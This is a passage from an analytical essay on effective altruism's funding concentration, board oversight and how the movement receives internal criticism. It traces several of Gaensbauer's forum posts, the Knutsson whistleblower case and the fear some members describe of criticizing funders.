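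The objection also doesn't settle the question of boards, because a charity's trustees have to serve its purposes, whoever funds it. One can accept that Moskovitz and Tuna may fund whatever they like and still ask whether a grantee's trustees have enough time and independence to oversee it.

### The funders since the FTX collapse

*Bad Omens in current EA Governance* made more specific demands than Gaensbauer's quick takes. It called for Effective Ventures to be split into independent projects, especially those that gave or received funding, and for funds to disclose their conflicts of interest. The split has largely happened, though the trustees decided on it only after FTX's failure gave them other reasons to reconsider the structure. The new structure has put more boards in charge of the projects but has done little to diversify their funding.

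In August 2023, EA Funds also announced a plan to separate from Open Philanthropy, which would match other donations two to one (calebp, 2023, *EA Funds organisational update*). Open Philanthropy would supply two-thirds of the matched money, so EA Funds would still depend heavily on it at first. But if Open Philanthropy would not otherwise have given the matching money, the plan reversed the 2018 problem for small donors, because each dollar they gave brought in two more instead of replacing one.

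Open Philanthropy itself accepted in 2024 that such heavy reliance on Good Ventures was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it didn't plan to leave any whole field in the near term, but Open Philanthropy thought many of these fields needed other funders.

Moskovitz left the EA Forum in 2025, and some people took this as a sign that he might also withdraw funding from the movement. In April, Gaensbauer argued that many were probably overestimating the connection, since other wealthy donors had always avoided the forum and still had stable relationships with the movement. Gaensbauer expected some link between Moskovitz's departure and lower funding, but suggested watching the grants made over the rest of the year.

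That was sensible advice, and more careful than the posts of 2023. Moskovitz and Tuna were founding board members of Open Philanthropy, and its chief executive worked closely with them, so they could influence its grants much more directly than through forum comments. Effective Ventures' trustees reported that it still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2025, but that year ended less than three months after Gaensbauer's post, so their report is weak evidence about the longer trend.

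In the 2026 critique, the former CEA employee who criticized the grants to local groups argues that CEA treats the aftermath of FTX largely as damage to its brand, to be repaired through growth and better communications. They think the deeper problem was that people had good reason to lose trust. They credit CEA with some useful work on this, including a published account of lessons from Effective Ventures, but want governance, transparency and accountability to come before growth.

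## How criticism is received in the movement

In the summer of 2022, a contest offered cash prizes for the best criticisms of effective altruism. Gaensbauer responded on 4 July with *(Self-)Criticism Doesn't Solve Problems. We Do.*, arguing that each extra essay was less valuable than the last and that the movement now criticized itself too much.

Gaensbauer didn't oppose the contest. Outsiders had published hostile op-eds for a decade without changing much, and they rarely had a good answer when effective altruists asked them what to do differently. Insiders knew more and cared whether the movement improved. But only people working together inside the movement had ever put a recommended change into practice, and finding faults couldn't replace that work. Gaensbauer therefore wanted critics to spend more time proposing solutions.

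One of the two commenters strongly agreed, having noticed that people who claim very different values often can't name anything they would do differently. The other agreed that self-criticism wasn't enough but doubted that there was too much of it. This commenter asked whether the same amount would still seem excessive if people did more to carry out changes, and suggested that a movement might need to generate many ideas before it could choose the best ones.

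The second commenter had the better argument. At most, Gaensbauer had shown that the movement acted on too little criticism, not that it received too much. An essay that repeats earlier ones is worth less than they were, but not every late entry is repetitive. Two months later, for example, a contest entry reviewed CEA's record and supported much of Gaensbauer's 2018 complaint.

The 2018 complaint mostly meets the standard that Gaensbauer set in 2022. It came from an insider and made four recommendations, one of which CEA soon adopted in substance. But its most basic demand was for an explanation of what was happening to donors' money, and a donor can ask for that without knowing how a fund should be run. Critics do well to propose solutions, but refusing to listen to them unless they do would favour organizations that tell outsiders too little to work out a solution.

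If only insiders can change the movement, it matters who counts as an insider. In *The Term "EA-Aligned" Carries Baggage*, posted on 15 July, Gaensbauer warned that the term reminded some people of the special language cult-like movements use to tell insiders from outsiders.

### Where to criticize

On 28 July, in *Going Too Meta and Avoiding Controversy Carries Risks Too*, Gaensbauer considered where people should criticize the movement. His case study was an essay by Scott Alexander, whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, is popular with effective altruists. Alexander had complained about some of the movement's self-criticism, using a post by the effective altruist Remmelt as an example. He said he hated singling out the post because a blog with about 50,000 readers could make a well-meaning person known forever for one mistake.

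Gaensbauer thought Alexander could have avoided the risk by putting that part of the essay on the EA Forum, which has far fewer readers. Remmelt took it well, and Alexander later named one of his comments among the best. Gaensbauer considered the risk to the movement's reputation greater. Many of the more than 600 comments under the essay debated whether effective altruism was purely utilitarian or compatible with religion, although a Christian group within the movement already had at least 500 members. Gaensbauer thought people on the forum could have corrected such mistakes more easily. He thought the same of complaints that effective altruists, to avoid drama, made only in vague posts on social media.

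One commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that someone who searches online and finds accusations that effective altruism is a cult run by billionaires, but no reply, will tend to believe the accusations. The commenter said the movement should therefore answer its critics in public, and that a sympathetic writer's blog was the easiest place to start. Another commenter asked what outsiders would think if they heard about a rule against criticizing the movement anywhere else.

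Gaensbauer denied proposing such a rule and accepted the blame for not making clear that insiders should post their criticisms on the forum as well. Gaensbauer also guessed that Alexander's essay would put off only a few people, which undermines most of the case study.

The general advice is better than the example. Gaensbauer had followed the advice in 2018 by posting the complaint about the two funds on the forum, where Beckstead answered it the same day. But CEA runs the forum, so critics of CEA who follow this advice have to rely on CEA's own site.

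### The whistleblower claim

On 15 January 2023, two months after FTX failed, Gaensbauer wrote in a quick take that the movement had not taken many whistleblowers seriously enough, and that it might have prevented many of its problems or resolved them sooner if it had. This is compatible with the complaint about excessive self-criticism, because a movement can publish a lot of criticism and still ignore the parts that matter.

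Gaensbauer named only one case, that of Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student who had worked for GiveWell and the Foundational Research Institute. In an online essay, Knutsson (2019) described two unpublished sets of guidelines on how to write about the long-term future. Beckstead wrote one, and managers at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which ran the institute, wrote the other. An EAF manager showed Knutsson both in July 2019. In their guidelines, the EAF managers encouraged people not to promote the view that the future will probably contain more bad than good, and suggested citing philosophers who disagreed with that view, including Beckstead. They meant the advice to cover scholarly publications as well as blogs, and they shared it with people EAF didn't employ.

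That same month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from an EAF manager that EAF might not have received the grant without the guidelines. He says he was also told, in essence, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them. He asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and it replied that it had nothing to add to the grant's web page. EAF didn't answer his questions either.

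EAF said it worried that people with certain pessimistic beliefs might do something harmful. Someone at EAF later explained on the forum that Beckstead's guidelines asked the other side to mention the risk of very bad futures, and that EAF had now published the guidelines. A forum user still thought the exchange looked uneven, because people on Beckstead's side already had reason to worry about such futures, while EAF was asking people on its own side to weaken the case for their views.

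This was a serious question about a funder's influence on ideas, but Knutsson also made weaker charges. He doubted a claim on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's CV about a national record for undergraduate performance. He also wrongly reported that a ghostwriter had written part of William MacAskill's book, and later apologized. Knutsson did not ask the people he criticized for comment before publishing, partly because he feared for his safety and partly because he didn't expect honest answers.

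Someone else linked to the essay on the forum, under the title *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, and asked readers to comment rather than just downvote. One reader who had downvoted it called it a "trumped up and petty drama piece" and objected that Knutsson had neither checked his claims nor given the accused a chance to reply. This reader did think the guidelines sounded reasonable. Another commenter said a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable. Much of the argument was about the CV and whether reading lists should be balanced, so the grant got little attention.

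The case gives Gaensbauer's claim some support, because Knutsson had reported something important and never got an answer. But forum users did read the essay, and several gave good reasons for disliking it. The essay also had nothing to do with FTX, so if Open Philanthropy had taken it seriously in 2019, the organization might have explained what it expected of grantees, but nobody would have learned about a fraud.

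Chana Messinger, another forum user, doubted that ignoring whistleblowers explained why so much had gone wrong, but thought something close to it might. Messinger asked Gaensbauer to say who had warned about which problems, whom they had told, and what that person could have done. Gaensbauer did not answer in the thread.

A reader also asked under this quick take why Gaensbauer wasn't writing a full post. Gaensbauer's reply about not being ready for the controversy is somewhat at odds with the previous summer's warning about avoiding it. But the reply doesn't show that anyone had silenced Gaensbauer, who expected "a lot of good questions" and lacked the time to answer them. On 30 January, Gaensbauer did publish a full post asking what people thought the movement "sucks at", which drew two comments. None of Gaensbauer's full posts over the next two years appears to return to the whistleblowers.

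### The link to Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad is a philosophy professor whose blog criticizes effective altruism. In November 2024, *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)* (Gaensbauer, 2024) linked to Thorstad's article on Scott Alexander's history with "human biodiversity", which Gaensbauer described as a modern version of so-called race science. An anonymous member of a private group had asked for someone to post the link, and Gaensbauer volunteered.

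The link post drew 26 comments and had a score of −8 in May 2025. Yet the commenter with the highest score, +30, sided with Thorstad on an important point. That commenter argued that a *New York Times* article about Alexander had not misled readers and that too many people had called it a smear before checking. A commenter who accused Gaensbauer of doing more than Alexander to associate the movement with the subject got only +1.

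On 20 December, after noticing several new downvotes, Gaensbauer listed possible reasons for them. The worse reasons were:

- wanting harsher criticism, or none on the forum, so as to weaken the association between the movement and the subject;
- wanting to protect the movement's image, without actually disagreeing;
- thinking that "so-called" was unfair to a genuine science;
- objecting to the description of the people involved as prominent thinkers associated with the movement.

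The better reasons were all faults in Thorstad's article:

- It did too little to separate most of Alexander's readers from a vocal minority who held the views in question.
- It brought new attention to Alexander's leaked emails and to the earlier exposure of his identity.
- It treated an old post that was mostly a joke as evidence of his real views.
- It didn't explain why the views were false.

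Gaensbauer chose to share the article and was fair to publish these objections to it. But the list is guesswork, since none of the people who downvoted the post had told Gaensbauer why. Gaensbauer also wrongly classes the third of the worse reasons as "optics or semantics", since someone who considers race science genuine disagrees with Gaensbauer about facts.

Gaensbauer's view of the movement's reputation also shifted. In July 2022, Gaensbauer blamed Alexander for exposing the movement to misunderstanding. By 2024, Gaensbauer still thought effective altruists often underrated their image problems, but considered them almost insignificant beside the danger that some would believe dehumanizing ideas based on junk science. Those priorities are better, and they are a good reason to discuss such an article even if doing so is embarrassing.

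### Comparing the scores

Gaensbauer has never had as good a score for these later posts as for the 2018 complaint.

| Post | Format | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about two donor funds, July 2018 | Full post | +73 |
| *(Self-)Criticism Doesn't Solve Problems. We Do.*, July 2022 | Full post | +5 |
| *Going Too Meta and Avoiding Controversy Carries Risks Too*, July 2022 | Full post | +3 |
| Claim about whistleblowers, January 2023 | Quick take | +10 |
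| Link to Thorstad's article, November 2024 | Link post | −8 in May 2025, +5 by July 2026 |

The low scores in the table don't necessarily show that the movement was losing patience with Gaensbauer, because low scores were also normal for Gaensbauer's posts on harmless subjects in 2022. A question about how to get people to come to local meetups scored 4, and a request for podcasts about technical AI alignment scored 13, though a question about how outside employers regard experience at EA organizations reached 41. The harmless posts did somewhat better on the whole, so criticism may have lost Gaensbauer some votes. Yet the 2018 complaint, which attacked a powerful organization most directly, scored higher than any of them. The two posts from July 2022 can't show hostility to criticism, because in one of them Gaensbauer said there was too much of it.

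Any of the eight motives on Gaensbauer's lists could explain the votes on the Thorstad link. Downvotes can make a post harder to find, but this one still got a long discussion, and its score later recovered. More importantly, someone who decides not to criticize a funder leaves no post to vote on, so the best evidence about suppression has to come from people's own accounts of staying silent.

### Fear of criticizing and the cost of criticism

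Several people have described such fears. In early 2023, a forum author who had done some funding work wrote that upsetting one of the few funders can feel like a lifetime ban from almost all senior positions in the movement. The author knew many of the funders and respected most of them, but still found them intimidating. Even when managers seem kind, an employee may decide that honest criticism isn't worth a small chance of lasting resentment. The author also thought organizations working on the long-term future got little public evaluation, partly because the people able to evaluate them were their friends and colleagues.

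A philosopher replied that many people had privately told him they didn't find the case for prioritizing the distant future very plausible, but had decided, rationally in his view, not to say so publicly. He thought leaders could easily miss this because the people around a funder mostly agree with the funder and feel safe raising small objections, which leads the funder to conclude that everyone feels safe.

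Two academics who published a critique of research on existential risk called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written, and said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some of the disagreements were about whether to publish it, and whether funders would then refuse to support them or their institutions.

Thorstad's experience was better. He wrote in 2023 that effective altruists often invited him to speak because of his critical blog, and that they were more open to critics than many other communities he belonged to. But he had been frightened at times, and he didn't rule out being punished later. These accounts are all anecdotal, and they don't really conflict, because a movement can welcome a well-known critic to its conferences while someone who needs a grant keeps quiet.

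The case against more criticism is that it has downsides, which critics rarely have to justify. Another forum author argued that the movement protects critics and punishes people who try to do things. Answering criticism takes time and hurts, and it can feel like important work when it isn't. If someone gives up a good project after a discouraging comment, nobody counts the loss. This is a stronger version of Gaensbauer's July 2022 argument, because it applies even to criticism that is correct but not worth the distraction.

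In reply, a commenter pointed out that the movement has no equivalent of peer review or fact-checkers. It relies mainly on readers to notice mistakes and say so, and without their corrections, false claims could influence decisions about millions of dollars. Another commenter thought the problem looks worse on the forum than it is, because most criticism happens there while most of the work happens elsewhere.

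The most useful reply came from a commenter who thought powerful people in the movement received too little criticism and ordinary members with new projects received far too much. On that view, Gaensbauer's 2018 complaint was justified despite its drawbacks, because it concerned a funder's employee who controlled over a million dollars of other people's money. Harsh criticism of a volunteer's first project might not be justified.

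Some people are also afraid to criticize the critics. One participant in the same discussion believed that critics gain so much standing that nobody can challenge them, but wouldn't name examples because those critics had more standing and "it could easily be bad for me".
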